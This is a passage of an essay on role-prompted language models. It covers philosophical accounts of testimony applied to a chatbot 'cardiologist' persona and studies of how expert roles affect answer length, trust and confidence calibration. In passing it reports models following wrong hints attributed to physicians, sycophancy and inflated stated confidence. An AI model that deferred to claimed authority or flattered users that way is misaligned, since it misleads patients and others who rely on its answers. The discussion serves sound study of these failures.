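The models in these experiments are several generations old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Trusting every answer does less harm when a model is nearly always right. But the effect of length depends on how people read, and may well persist with newer models. Since the 38 role descriptions lengthened answers without making them more accurate, an expert role probably increases trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Neither study tested this directly, but a study could show patients the same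 advice with and without the cardiologist persona and ask how much they believe it.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use "epistemia" for a broader condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They point out that a search engine gives people several documents to compare, while a chatbot merges its sources into one answer. This removes much of the evidence that Goldman's layperson would use, such as who wrote each document and who paid for it. But the three authors go too far in claiming that nothing in the text-generation process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues extracted from the models distinguished them imperfectly but well above chance. The default explanations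 didn't convey this information to readers.

Language models are also susceptible to signs of authority. Mammen and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine to eleven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. After each question they added a hint that named a kind of person and the answer that person favoured. For medicine, the person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without hints. Wrong hints attributed to the student lowered its score by 1.9 percentage points. Wrong hints attributed to the physician lowered it by 35.6 points and made the model more confident in its answers. Correct hints attributed to the physician raised its score by 38.1 points.

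Whether this is a bias depends on how often the endorser is right. Outside the experiment, a physician's answer to a medical question is usually good evidence, and a model that gave it no weight might make more mistakes. In the experiment, each title accompanied right and wrong answers equally often, so it didn't indicate which answers were right, but the models had no information about this. The same weakness could matter in ordinary use, because any user can claim to be a physician and insist that the two drugs are safe together.

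Mammen and colleagues also found signs that models connect expert titles with expert wording. They ran answers in expert and lay wording through the models, with no titles attached, and recorded the average difference in internal activity. When they subtracted this difference while a model was answering, the model was less likely to follow a physician's wrong hint. They conclude that the models have an internal representation of expertise that doesn't depend on particular keywords. However, the procedure might simply make a model less responsive to hints, so the evidence would be stronger if subtracting an unrelated pattern of activity had no such effect.

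If expert wording can sway a model, it could distort experiments in which one model grades another's answers, as in the study of 38 roles. The judge in that study, Claude Haiku 4.5, wasn't among the eleven models, and it didn't grade the role-prompted answers as more accurate. But a company that has one model play a cardiologist and another check the advice should give the checker the same wrong answer in a cardiologist's style and in a layperson's, to see whether it catches the error equally often.

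## Whether a role-played statement counts as testimony

People learned most of what they know about medicine or history, and even their own date of birth, from being told. They rarely examine the teller as carefully as Goldman's layperson examines two rival experts. When a pharmacist tells the woman with two prescriptions not to take simvastatin with clarithromycin, she can simply believe him. His warning is testimony, which is a statement that the speaker offers, and the hearer takes, as a reason to believe. The cardiologist persona can produce the same sentence. Whether she can believe it in the same way depends on why testimony is a reason to believe, and on whether a statement produced in a role can be testimony.

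### Why being told something is a reason to believe it

Reductionists think the patient needs evidence that the pharmacist is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces this view to David Hume and distinguishes two versions. Global reductionists ask for evidence that people's reports are reliable in general, while local reductionists ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. Either way, the patient's justification consists of perception (she heard him), memory (such reports have been right before) and inference. The same reasoning would work with a chatbot's answer, so it matters little to a reductionist whether the persona testifies.

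Reductionists say that evidence of a speaker's reliability can't ultimately rest on testimony, which makes it hard to get for a chatbot. Almost everything a patient knows about a chatbot's accuracy comes from other people's reports of tests. Critics of reductionism raise the same difficulty about human speakers. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she has no record of his past directions, and three-year-olds learn from their parents long before they can check how often their parents are right.

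Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, conclude that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Their opponents reply with Jennifer Lackey's case, in which aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be odd because she has no idea what the marks mean to aliens or whether aliens tell the truth.

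A chatbot's answer is less mysterious than the notebook, because the network learned from human writing and most users have some experience of chatbots. But Reid's defence of the default depends on human nature. He thought people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, and have some sense of when not to believe them. Post-training may give a model a substitute for the disposition to tell the truth. But readers developed their sense of whom to distrust among people, and participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did only a little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. An entitlement to believe strangers therefore doesn't automatically extend to personas. Lackey's compromise requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have some positive reasons for belief, though weaker ones than reductionists demand.

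Assurance views start from what a speaker does when telling someone something. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, which makes the statement a reason to believe. He distinguishes this kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the room even if he left it by accident, but nobody can give an assurance by accident. Moran doesn't claim that every assurance is a good reason, since that also depends on things like the speaker's sincerity.

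*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If a woman tells a man who seems to need the time that it is noon, and he doesn't treat this as any reason to believe it, she has grounds to feel slighted. She would have no such grounds if he had overheard her telling someone else, or if he doubted her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. In Hinchman's definition, S sincerely tells A that p if and only if A recognises that S, in asserting that p, intends A to gain a prima facie entitlement to believe p (one that contrary evidence can defeat) through this very recognition. If someone then challenges A about p, A can hold S accountable for producing a reason, and can complain that S misled him if she has none.

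The patient slights the pharmacist if she ignores his warning because she doesn't trust him. She slights nobody by closing the chatbot's window, so by this standard the persona doesn't seem to tell her anything.

Lackey objects that the assurance adds nothing to the hearer's justification. Suppose the patient's sister overhears the warning. The pharmacist has assured only the patient, but if the sisters know equally much about the pharmacist, they seem equally justified in believing the warning. This is a strong objection to the idea that assurance makes a belief more likely to be true. It doesn't affect the other half of Hinchman's account, since only the patient can go back to the pharmacist and say "You told me". An advice service can make its users' beliefs much more likely to be true without entitling them to this complaint.

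### Whether a line in a role can be an assertion

One could argue, on any of these views, that a role-prompted model's statements aren't testimony. Testimony requires assertion, an actor doesn't assert the lines she speaks in a role, and a role-prompted model also speaks in a role.

The premise about players is true of ordinary fiction. An actor who says on stage that the two drugs are safe together hasn't lied, even if he knows better, and an audience member who acts on the line can't blame him. But pretence may cover only part of what someone says. A guide at Hadrian's Wall, dressed as a Roman soldier, tells visitors that he marched here from Gaul and that the wall runs from coast to coast. He is asserting only the claim about the wall, and the visitors can easily tell. The sentence "In my practice I hold simvastatin during a macrolide course" combines pretence with advice. The practice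 is make-believe, but the patient wants to use the advice about simvastatin.

Pretence also depends on the audience playing along. If the actor puts on a white coat and answers questions at a hospital's information desk, he can't excuse bad advice by saying he was in character. People who use a medical advice service aren't playing along, even if they know the cardiologist isn't a person. Even a patient who typed the role prompt herself isn't playing along, because she wants to know whether to take her tablets.

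A company spokesperson plays a different kind of role. She reads words that someone else wrote and may privately think they are false. The company still makes an assertion through her, and it can't disown the statement by pointing out that she didn't believe it. So a statement made in a role can still be an assertion, with someone other than the speaker responsible for it.

The premise that testimony requires assertion is also disputable. Lackey points out that people can testify by nodding. Zimmerman (2008), in a review that shares the title of her book, *Learning from Words*, replies that a nod with a conventional meaning may itself be an assertion. More importantly, Lackey splits testimony in two. In speaker testimony, someone intends to communicate that p by the content of what she does. In hearer testimony, a hearer need only reasonably take an act of communication as intended to convey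 that p. Zimmerman finds the split inelegant and not very useful, but it suits the patient's situation, because she reasonably reads the answer as information about her drugs, whatever happened inside the network. Someone would still have to show that the output is an act of communication, and if the act is the hospital's rather than the model's, the hospital is the testifier.

The remaining premise is that the model speaks in a role. An actor can drop his role and speak for himself, but a model without a role prompt still speaks as the Assistant, which is also a character. So if speaking as a character prevents assertion, no chatbot has ever asserted anything. And if the Assistant can assert that two drugs are dangerous together, it is hard to see why adding "You are a cardiologist" should stop it from doing so.

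The role prompt therefore matters very little to this argument. Bell notes that most accounts of testimony require a communicative intention, which is a mental state, and that present AI systems probably have none. This is a better reason to deny that the persona testifies, and it applies equally to the Assistant. Philosophers who explain mental states by their function may disagree, but changing the job title in the prompt wouldn't affect that dispute.

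### Who vouches for the answer

If the model can't vouch for the warning, the organisation that wrote the role might. A hospital that puts a cardiologist persona on its website has invited patients to rely on what the persona tells them. But Hinchman's definition concerns a particular claim, and probably nobody at the hospital has considered the sentence the patient reads, so the hospital can't have intended her to believe that sentence in particular.

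An employer who authorises a spokesperson is in a similar position, since it is bound by statements it hasn't seen. A tribunal in British Columbia treated a chatbot in much the same way in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Legal liability isn't the same as testimony, since a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty kettle even though no statement is involved. But the case shows that an organisation can be held responsible for a statement that none of its staff wrote.

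The hospital can give a general assurance, such as "We have tested this service on drug interactions and stand behind its answers." The patient then has to combine that assurance with the answer on her screen. Her reason for believing the warning is partly an inference about a tested device and partly trust in the people who tested it. It may be just as good a reason as the kind Hinchman describes, but it isn't that kind, because his requires only that she understand the speaker.

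Operators often withdraw part of the assurance. A page may introduce "your cardiologist" and add in small print that answers can be wrong and that users should consult a doctor. Hinchman observes that a speaker can avoid accountability for an assertion by preventing the hearer from taking it as an attempt to tell him something. A disclaimer has this effect if the user notices it. If she doesn't, the persona's presentation still invites her trust, even though the operator has declined responsibility for it.

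Whether a statement counts as testimony matters when someone challenges the person repeating it. Suppose a woman's sister asks how she knows that two drugs are dangerous together. If a pharmacist told her, she can say so and leave him to justify the claim. If a hospital's chatbot told her, she can refer her sister to the hospital. But if she typed "You are a board-certified cardiologist" into a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has offered to vouch for the answer as a cardiologist's. The developer didn't write the role, the persona can't answer a complaint, and she can hardly give herself an assurance about pharmacology by typing the prompt.

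### A teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

A model might be able to pass on knowledge even if it has none itself. Many philosophers have held that a hearer can learn something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism on faith and accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so after consulting reliable sources, she tells her class of nine-year-olds that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this and so doesn't know it, yet the children seem to come to know it from her.

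In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel contrast Stella with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father has lost his voice and needs help with his internet connection. Ian phones the provider and repeats its instructions to his father without understanding them. His father learns what to do, but a defender of the principle can say that Ian merely relays the provider's words, as an answering machine would. That reply is harder to make about Stella, because she explains and endorses what she teaches.

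Paul Faulkner replies that somebody earlier in the chain knew. The children inherit their knowledge from the biologists, and Stella passes it along. The simvastatin warning fits this account fairly well. Pharmacologists established the interaction and wrote about it, the network learned from their writing, and the patient may now know what they knew. The chain is hard to trace because training blends many texts into one set of weights, but a well-read pharmacist couldn't say which book taught him about clarithromycin either.

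A correct answer about two rare drugs that nobody has studied together would have no such chain behind it. Carter and Nickel describe a similar human case. Three physicists hold a religious tenet that the existence of a certain particle would undermine. One of them observes the particle and submits the result to *Nature*, where the other two referee it and replicate it. None of them believes it. Stella, now teaching physics, presents the result to her class, and Carter and Nickel think that the class can know that the particle exists. If so, a hearer can gain knowledge through a chain of people who all lack it, and a model's lack of beliefs doesn't by itself prevent its users from learning from it. But the physicists followed careful methods and checked each other's work, and someone would have to establish something comparable about the model's inference.

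Robert Audi's response to the case of Stella is a bigger problem for a role-prompted model than for her. He argues that if she would teach whatever the school required, true or not, her pupils don't know what she tells them. If they have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they do know, but their knowledge doesn't rest entirely on her testimony. One can defend Stella by saying that she follows the evidence and not the headteacher. This defense is weaker for a model, because an operator may be able to change what it says about simvastatin by editing the prompt, as the experiments with ignorant characters suggest. The patient's belief is then safe only if the operator wants true answers and has written a prompt that produces them, and the patient can't tell from the answer whether either is true.

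Sebastian Kletzl offers another way to save the principle. He reads Stella's statement as short for "According to the biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know. One could similarly read the persona's warning as "According to the medical literature, these drugs are dangerous together." This reading requires that the speaker can point to the source. Stella can point to her lecture notes, but a model answering from its weights alone has no notes to consult and may supply a reference that doesn't exist. A deployed system that retrieves the drug's leaflet and quotes it is in a position much closer to Stella's.

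Stella is reliable because she can weigh evidence, knows which claims it supports, and has decided to keep her faith out of the lesson. Zimmerman notes Lackey's admission that speakers who can pass on knowledge they lack will probably have to meet other psychological conditions, often more demanding ones. A model's reliability comes from its training, and perhaps from its tools. So Stella's case supports the conclusion that a model's disbelief or lack of belief doesn't by itself prevent a hearer from gaining knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that a given model is reliable.

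Zimmerman doubts that the Stella example shows belief to be as unimportant as Lackey supposes. If the children found out why Stella rejects what she teaches, some might come to share her view, which suggests that they had assumed she believed what she was teaching. He adds that liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like Stella, so listeners are right to be wary of statements that don't reflect the speaker's own views.

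This caution applies only in part to models. Stella's disbelief is a contrary opinion from someone who has seen the evidence, and a pupil could reasonably wonder about it. A patient who learns that the model has no opinion about simvastatin hasn't learned that anyone disagrees with the warning. She should worry more about the sycophancy Bell mentions, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A patient who writes "It's fine to take both, isn't it?" might get a different answer from one who asks neutrally, and that would undermine her reason to believe the answer far more than the model's lack of belief does.

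### Whether language models are indifferent to truth

*ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) makes a broader accusation, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. The paper calls speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker produces it without concern for truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing. It argues that a language model's output is at least soft bullshit, even when correct, because the model's job is to produce plausible text. It also objects to calling a model's errors "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

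An expert role seems to make the charge of bullshitting worse, because the user is asking the model for a manner of speaking. An untrained actor who improvises a doctor's lines by picking whatever sounds medical is a good example of Frankfurt's bullshitter.

"Indifferent to the truth" can describe a person who doesn't care about it or a thing that has no attitudes at all. A thermometer is indifferent in the second sense, but its reading still depends on the temperature. If a language model has no attitudes, it is indifferent in that sense too, which leaves open whether its answers depend on the facts. Among people, indifference is a good predictor of error because concern for the truth is what makes them check their claims. Training might make a model's answers accurate without that concern.

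The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues extracted from older models tended to be higher for right answers, which suggests that a model's output is sensitive to truth to some extent. But this sensitivity is indirect. If a new trial overturned the advice on simvastatin tomorrow, the model's weights would stay the same until someone retrained it. And where human raters prefer a confident or agreeable answer to a true one, training on their ratings can make the model's answers less accurate.

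Hicks and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who treats the persona's earnest tone as a sign of a conscientious speaker. Their argument doesn't establish that the model is unreliable about drug interactions, since that has to be settled by testing. It also matters for assurance views, on which someone who vouches for a claim presents herself as having taken care over it. If nothing in the model takes care, the care must come from the people who built and tested the system.

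### Instrument or testifier

If the persona doesn't testify, the patient may instead be reading an instrument. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes what this would involve for scientists. She follows a common distinction between reliance, which can only be disappointed, and trust, which can be betrayed. On this view, one can trust only an agent who can take responsibility. People who cross a bridge rely on the bridge and trust the engineers. Likewise, a scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand trusts colleagues who do.

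Koskinen argues that AI breaks this arrangement. She borrows Paul Humphreys's notion of essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about it that bears on the reliability of its results. Many AI systems are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers. Nobody understands such a system well enough to take full responsibility for it, so the chain of trust ends in a machine that can't be held to account. Similarly, the hospital can explain to the patient how it tested the chatbot, but not exactly how the network arrived at this answer.

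Responsibility may not require so much understanding, since doctors took responsibility for prescribing aspirin without it. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes a similar point against Koskinen, using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if empirical tests have established its reliability for the task and trustworthy researchers carried out the tests. Scientists still need to trust the researchers who evaluated the system.

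The reply works well for AlphaFold2, whose predictions researchers can compare with shapes measured in a laboratory. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers any question in any role, because a test under one prompt doesn't cover the others. Koskinen also notes that instruments can have value judgements built into them, and a role may add one. If an operator assigns the role of emergency physician and the model then calls more cases urgent, the operator has in effect decided, perhaps without realising it, how many false alarms to accept for each missed emergency. In this case, at least, the operator can be identified and held responsible for that decision.

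Those who find "instrument" an inadequate description of AI often compare it with a human expert. A patient trusts her cardiologist without following his reasoning in detail, so perhaps she may also trust an equally opaque machine. Éloïse Boisseau argues against this analogy in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems* (*Synthese*, 2026). In the abstract on PhilPeople, she disputes that being equally opaque makes experts and AI systems alike "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses.

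Boisseau is right that opacity can't justify trust in either the cardiologist or the network, since a fortune-teller's reasoning is opaque too. The two kinds of opacity also differ, because another cardiologist can question the first cardiologist's reasons, while no other network or engineer can fully go through the network's. And a patient doesn't trust her cardiologist blindly if she knows that his colleagues and a licensing board watch for mistakes.

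Majszak and Sartori reply that Boisseau's objections fail. They read the analogy modestly, as a claim about authority and trust, not expertise. Read this way, it answers the objection from opacity. If opacity doesn't prevent a layperson from reasonably relying on an expert, it doesn't automatically prevent her from relying on a machine. She still needs a positive reason to rely on the machine, and that reason can't be the professional training and accountability she takes for granted in a doctor. The dispute is therefore partly about how much the analogy is meant to show. Koskinen's distinction is a bigger problem for Majszak and Sartori's use of the word "trust", because a source that can't take responsibility can deserve reliance without being able to betray anyone.

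Others propose a third category. Duede, writing in *Synthese* in 2022, argues that deep learning shares features with both instruments and experts, but that what justifies belief in its reliability can't be reduced to what justifies belief in either. Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony. He and Boaz Miller had earlier described "quasi-trust" in instruments, in which the user has normative expectations about how a device should function. With these terms, philosophers don't have to attribute intentions to a model. Bell doubts that the terms help much, since someone who calls the persona's warning AI-testimony still doesn't know when to believe it.

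Bell prefers to treat the model as if it were a human testifier when this helps answer a particular question, without claiming that it is one. He draws on Mary Hesse's account of how scientists reason from analogies, in which an inference is good only if the two things are alike in the respects that matter to it. Goldman's warning about disciples who copy a guru applies well to three personas that share one set of weights, because it depends only on how the sources' errors are correlated. Hinchman's claim that a hearer may hold the speaker accountable doesn't apply, because a persona can't be held accountable for anything, and a patient injured by its advice should complain to the hospital instead.

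## How well confidence matches accuracy in an expert role

Patients often ask doctors how sure they are, and the answer helps them decide whether to get a second opinion. The woman with two prescriptions can ask the cardiologist persona the same question. A reply of "95%" helps her only if the persona's answers at that confidence are right about 95% of the time, or at least more often than its answers at lower confidence. Researchers can test for both, and can also test whether the number depends on how likely the model is to be right or on the job title in the prompt.

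### Measures of confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c, for every c

The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts n answers into groups, called bins, by their stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and compares the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

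ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and a perfect score is 0. The Brier score treats answers one at a time. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is again better. Neither measure isolates discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. For that, researchers often use a quantity called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

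AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Perfect discrimination scores 1 and none at all scores 0.5. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiments scored about 0.6.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions about drug interactions in two roles and gets 70 right each time. As an expert it always states 95% confidence, and as a layperson it always states 60%. Each role's answers all fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25 for the expert and |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10 for the layperson. The expert's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725, and the layperson's is 0.7 × 0.40² + 0.3 × 0.60² = 0.22. The layperson role does better on both measures. But the AUROC is 0.5 in both roles, because confidence that never varies can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

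In every row of this table, the model answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly. When a model with accuracy a always states the same confidence c, its Brier score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². Stating 70% every time would make the second term zero and leave a score of 0.21. To get a lower (better) score with the same accuracy, the model has to vary its confidence. For example, it could state 90% on 50 questions and get 45 right, and state 50% on the other 50 and get 25 right.

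| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time (expert role) | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time (layperson role) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The patient could use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check only in the last row. A real model has produced a result close to the third row. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a set of school mathematics problems, prompting it to reason step by step. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but because the stated confidence never varied, it couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

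### Confidence in expert and layperson roles

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how roles affect confidence in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They used physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school and college level from MMLU and at expert level from GPQA. They modelled the design on Don Moore and Paul Healy's work on people, who tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones.

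Before assigning roles, Xu and colleagues compared ways of asking for confidence. When a model answered a question and rated its confidence in the same reply, it was badly overconfident on hard questions. GPT-4o, for example, got 35% of the GPQA chemistry questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.485. Xu and colleagues then separated the two requests, a method they call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. One prompt asks the model how many of ten questions it can answer correctly, without letting it answer them, and another asks for the answers. With this method, GPT-4o predicted that it would get 51% of the chemistry questions right, and got 38%.

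Xu and colleagues' method reduced Llama's average expected calibration error (ECE) across the nine combinations of subject and level from 0.270 to 0.145. They report a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o, but they seem to have swapped its averages with Claude's. The nine scores they list for GPT-4o average 0.232 with the ordinary method and 0.132 with theirs, a reduction of 43%, while Claude's fall from 0.332 to 0.138, a reduction of 58.4%. The method also did well on 100 short factual questions without answer options. When GPT-4o answered and stated its confidence at the same time, it claimed 87% confidence and got 31% right. When asked for the two separately, it predicted 25% and got 36% right.

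The method can make models underconfident on easy questions, and Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) in college biology rose from 0.014 to 0.171. It also predicts only how many answers will be right, so a patient told to expect seven correct answers out of ten doesn't know which three to doubt.

Xu and colleagues used the same method to compare the roles of an expert in the subject, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. All three models gave higher predictions for the expert and lower ones for the layperson, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The stable accuracy fits the other experiments on roles. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) also found mostly small changes in accuracy, in both directions, when models answered MMLU questions in a role.

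To measure the effect on confidence, Xu and colleagues calculated how much more a model overestimated a role than itself:

(confidence in the role − accuracy in the role) − (confidence in itself − its own accuracy)

For example, suppose a model gets six questions out of ten right whatever its role, but predicts seven for itself, nine for the expert and four for the layperson. Subtracting the model's own overconfidence from each role's gives the expert a score of (0.9 − 0.6) − (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.2 and the layperson a score of −0.3. Xu and colleagues found clearly positive scores for experts and negative ones for laypeople, and they conclude that expert personas can easily inflate a model's confidence.

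Their prompts support a narrower conclusion, that models predict higher scores for experts than for laypeople. To get answers, they told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To get confidence, they described someone called A, an expert or a layperson in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. The model was therefore predicting another person's score. It is sensible to predict that a layperson would get few doctoral-level physics questions right. The prediction turns out too low because a model told it is a layperson still answers better than a layperson would. The experiment doesn't directly show that a cardiologist persona would overstate its confidence if a patient asked how sure it was.

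In another experiment, Xu and colleagues told models that they were a person of a given race, gender and age group, then asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude predicted lower scores than they achieved in every role. The gap differed by group, while their accuracy again barely changed. GPT-4o's predictions varied less between groups. Xu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Asian roles made the models more or less confident. An identity in the prompt can therefore change a model's prediction of its own score with little effect on its accuracy. A professional title plausibly does the same, since text about experts is full of claims to know things, but that is an inference from these results.

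### "Confident" and "cautious" roles

Xiong and colleagues had found almost no effect two years earlier. They began a prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then had a 2023 version of ChatGPT reason step by step, answer and state its confidence. The ECE was 0.274 in the confident role and 0.281 in the cautious one, so the cautious role was, if anything, slightly worse calibrated. The AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.595, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the confident role, the model got 71% of its answers right, so its ECE would be consistent with an average stated confidence of about 98%.

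Several differences in design could explain why Xu and colleagues found a large effect and Xiong and colleagues didn't. "Cautious" describes a temperament, while "layperson" implies ignorance of the subject, which is a reason to expect a low score. Xiong and colleagues asked for confidence right after the model had written an argument for its answer, and that argument may have affected the score more than one word at the start of the prompt. Xu and colleagues asked without any answer in view, and about a third person. Confidence also had little room to vary in the older model Xiong and colleagues used, because models in their study mostly stated between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. An experimenter could find out which difference matters by giving the same models both kinds of role and asking for confidence in both ways.

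A role-prompted model can also word an answer cautiously while reporting high numerical confidence. The role descriptions in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* added caveats to the answers, but a model that writes "absent other concerns" in its role might still report 95% confidence.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. More recent work is less directly relevant. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) gave models personality traits instead of professions, and found that the effect of several traits on over- and underconfidence depended on the model or the dataset. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), models with assigned roles were overconfident in all four scenarios. But the researchers chose the statements to produce disagreement, so the sample was unusual, and the models might have been overconfident even without the roles.

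Other studies show that a model's stated confidence can easily change even when the question stays the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that approving, critical and irrelevant remarks added to prompts each raised the stated confidence of three small models, with approving remarks raising it most. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

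The wording of the question also affects stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence varied more when researchers reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for an answer. These findings make it unsafe to assume that a model's stated confidence in a pharmacology answer depends only on the pharmacology, though they don't establish how much a cardiologist role would change it in a current model.

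### Stated confidence and other signals

A model's certainty can be estimated from the percentage it states or from its token probabilities, such as those it gives to the letters A to D on a multiple-choice question. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two measures in small open-weight models. On MMLU-Pro, the five models in their main analysis got 16% to 29% of questions right. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities they gave to their chosen letters. This pattern did not appear on easier tests, where stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

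Token probabilities aren't a neutral standard for checking a model's stated confidence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used token probabilities, one of the five models still had an ECE of 0.497 on MMLU-Pro. The result also depends on whether the tester uses the raw probability of the chosen letter or divides it by the total probability of all the valid answers. In one case, this choice changed the ECE from 0.891 to 0.066.

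Asking a model to close the gap may not work. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* also tested an instruction to make stated confidence reflect the model's token probabilities, and the instruction made no significant difference. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a compact circuit in the network and reports that intervening on this circuit substantially improves calibration. If so, some of the inflation comes from how the model produces its confidence rating, not only from factual errors.

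However, *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) reports experiments in which accuracy rose with stated confidence for both people and models.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating an answer several times. The share of replies that agree can then serve as another signal of confidence. Xiong and colleagues took five replies from GPT-3.5 to each question. On the school mathematics problems, agreement among the replies had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for the confidence the model stated in a single reply. On professional law questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.656.

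If a model's behaviour depends on an internal signal, that would be one reason to take the signal seriously. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They rescaled its token probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions, which gave an AUROC of 0.90. They then repeated the 1,000 questions with a fifth option, not answering, and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. The model declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence in the first round predicted which ones it declined far better than question difficulty did.

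However, the model used this signal only loosely. Its accuracy rose to just 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest confidence, its accuracy should have been roughly 94%, given an AUROC of 0.90 and assuming that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. A model can therefore contain a good indication of which answers are right and still answer many questions it should decline.

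Kumaran and colleagues also asked four models to rate their own answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But they helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the ratings and the probabilities each reflect only part of a richer internal state.

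The right confidence signal to use depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants its chatbot to refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist should use whichever signal best separates right from wrong answers on questions like its patients'. Someone studying what an expert role changes should record several signals at once. If a cardiologist prompt raises the stated confidence from 60% to 95% but leaves the token probabilities and accuracy unchanged, it has changed only the confidence the persona expresses. If the token probabilities also rise but accuracy doesn't, the role has also distorted a signal that an operator might have used as a check. Neither Karmakar and Chatterjee nor Kumaran and colleagues assigned expert roles, so their results don't show which of these happens.

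### Whether a model has any confidence to report

The word "confidence" normally refers to a state of mind, a degree of belief that philosophers call a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean this literally. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

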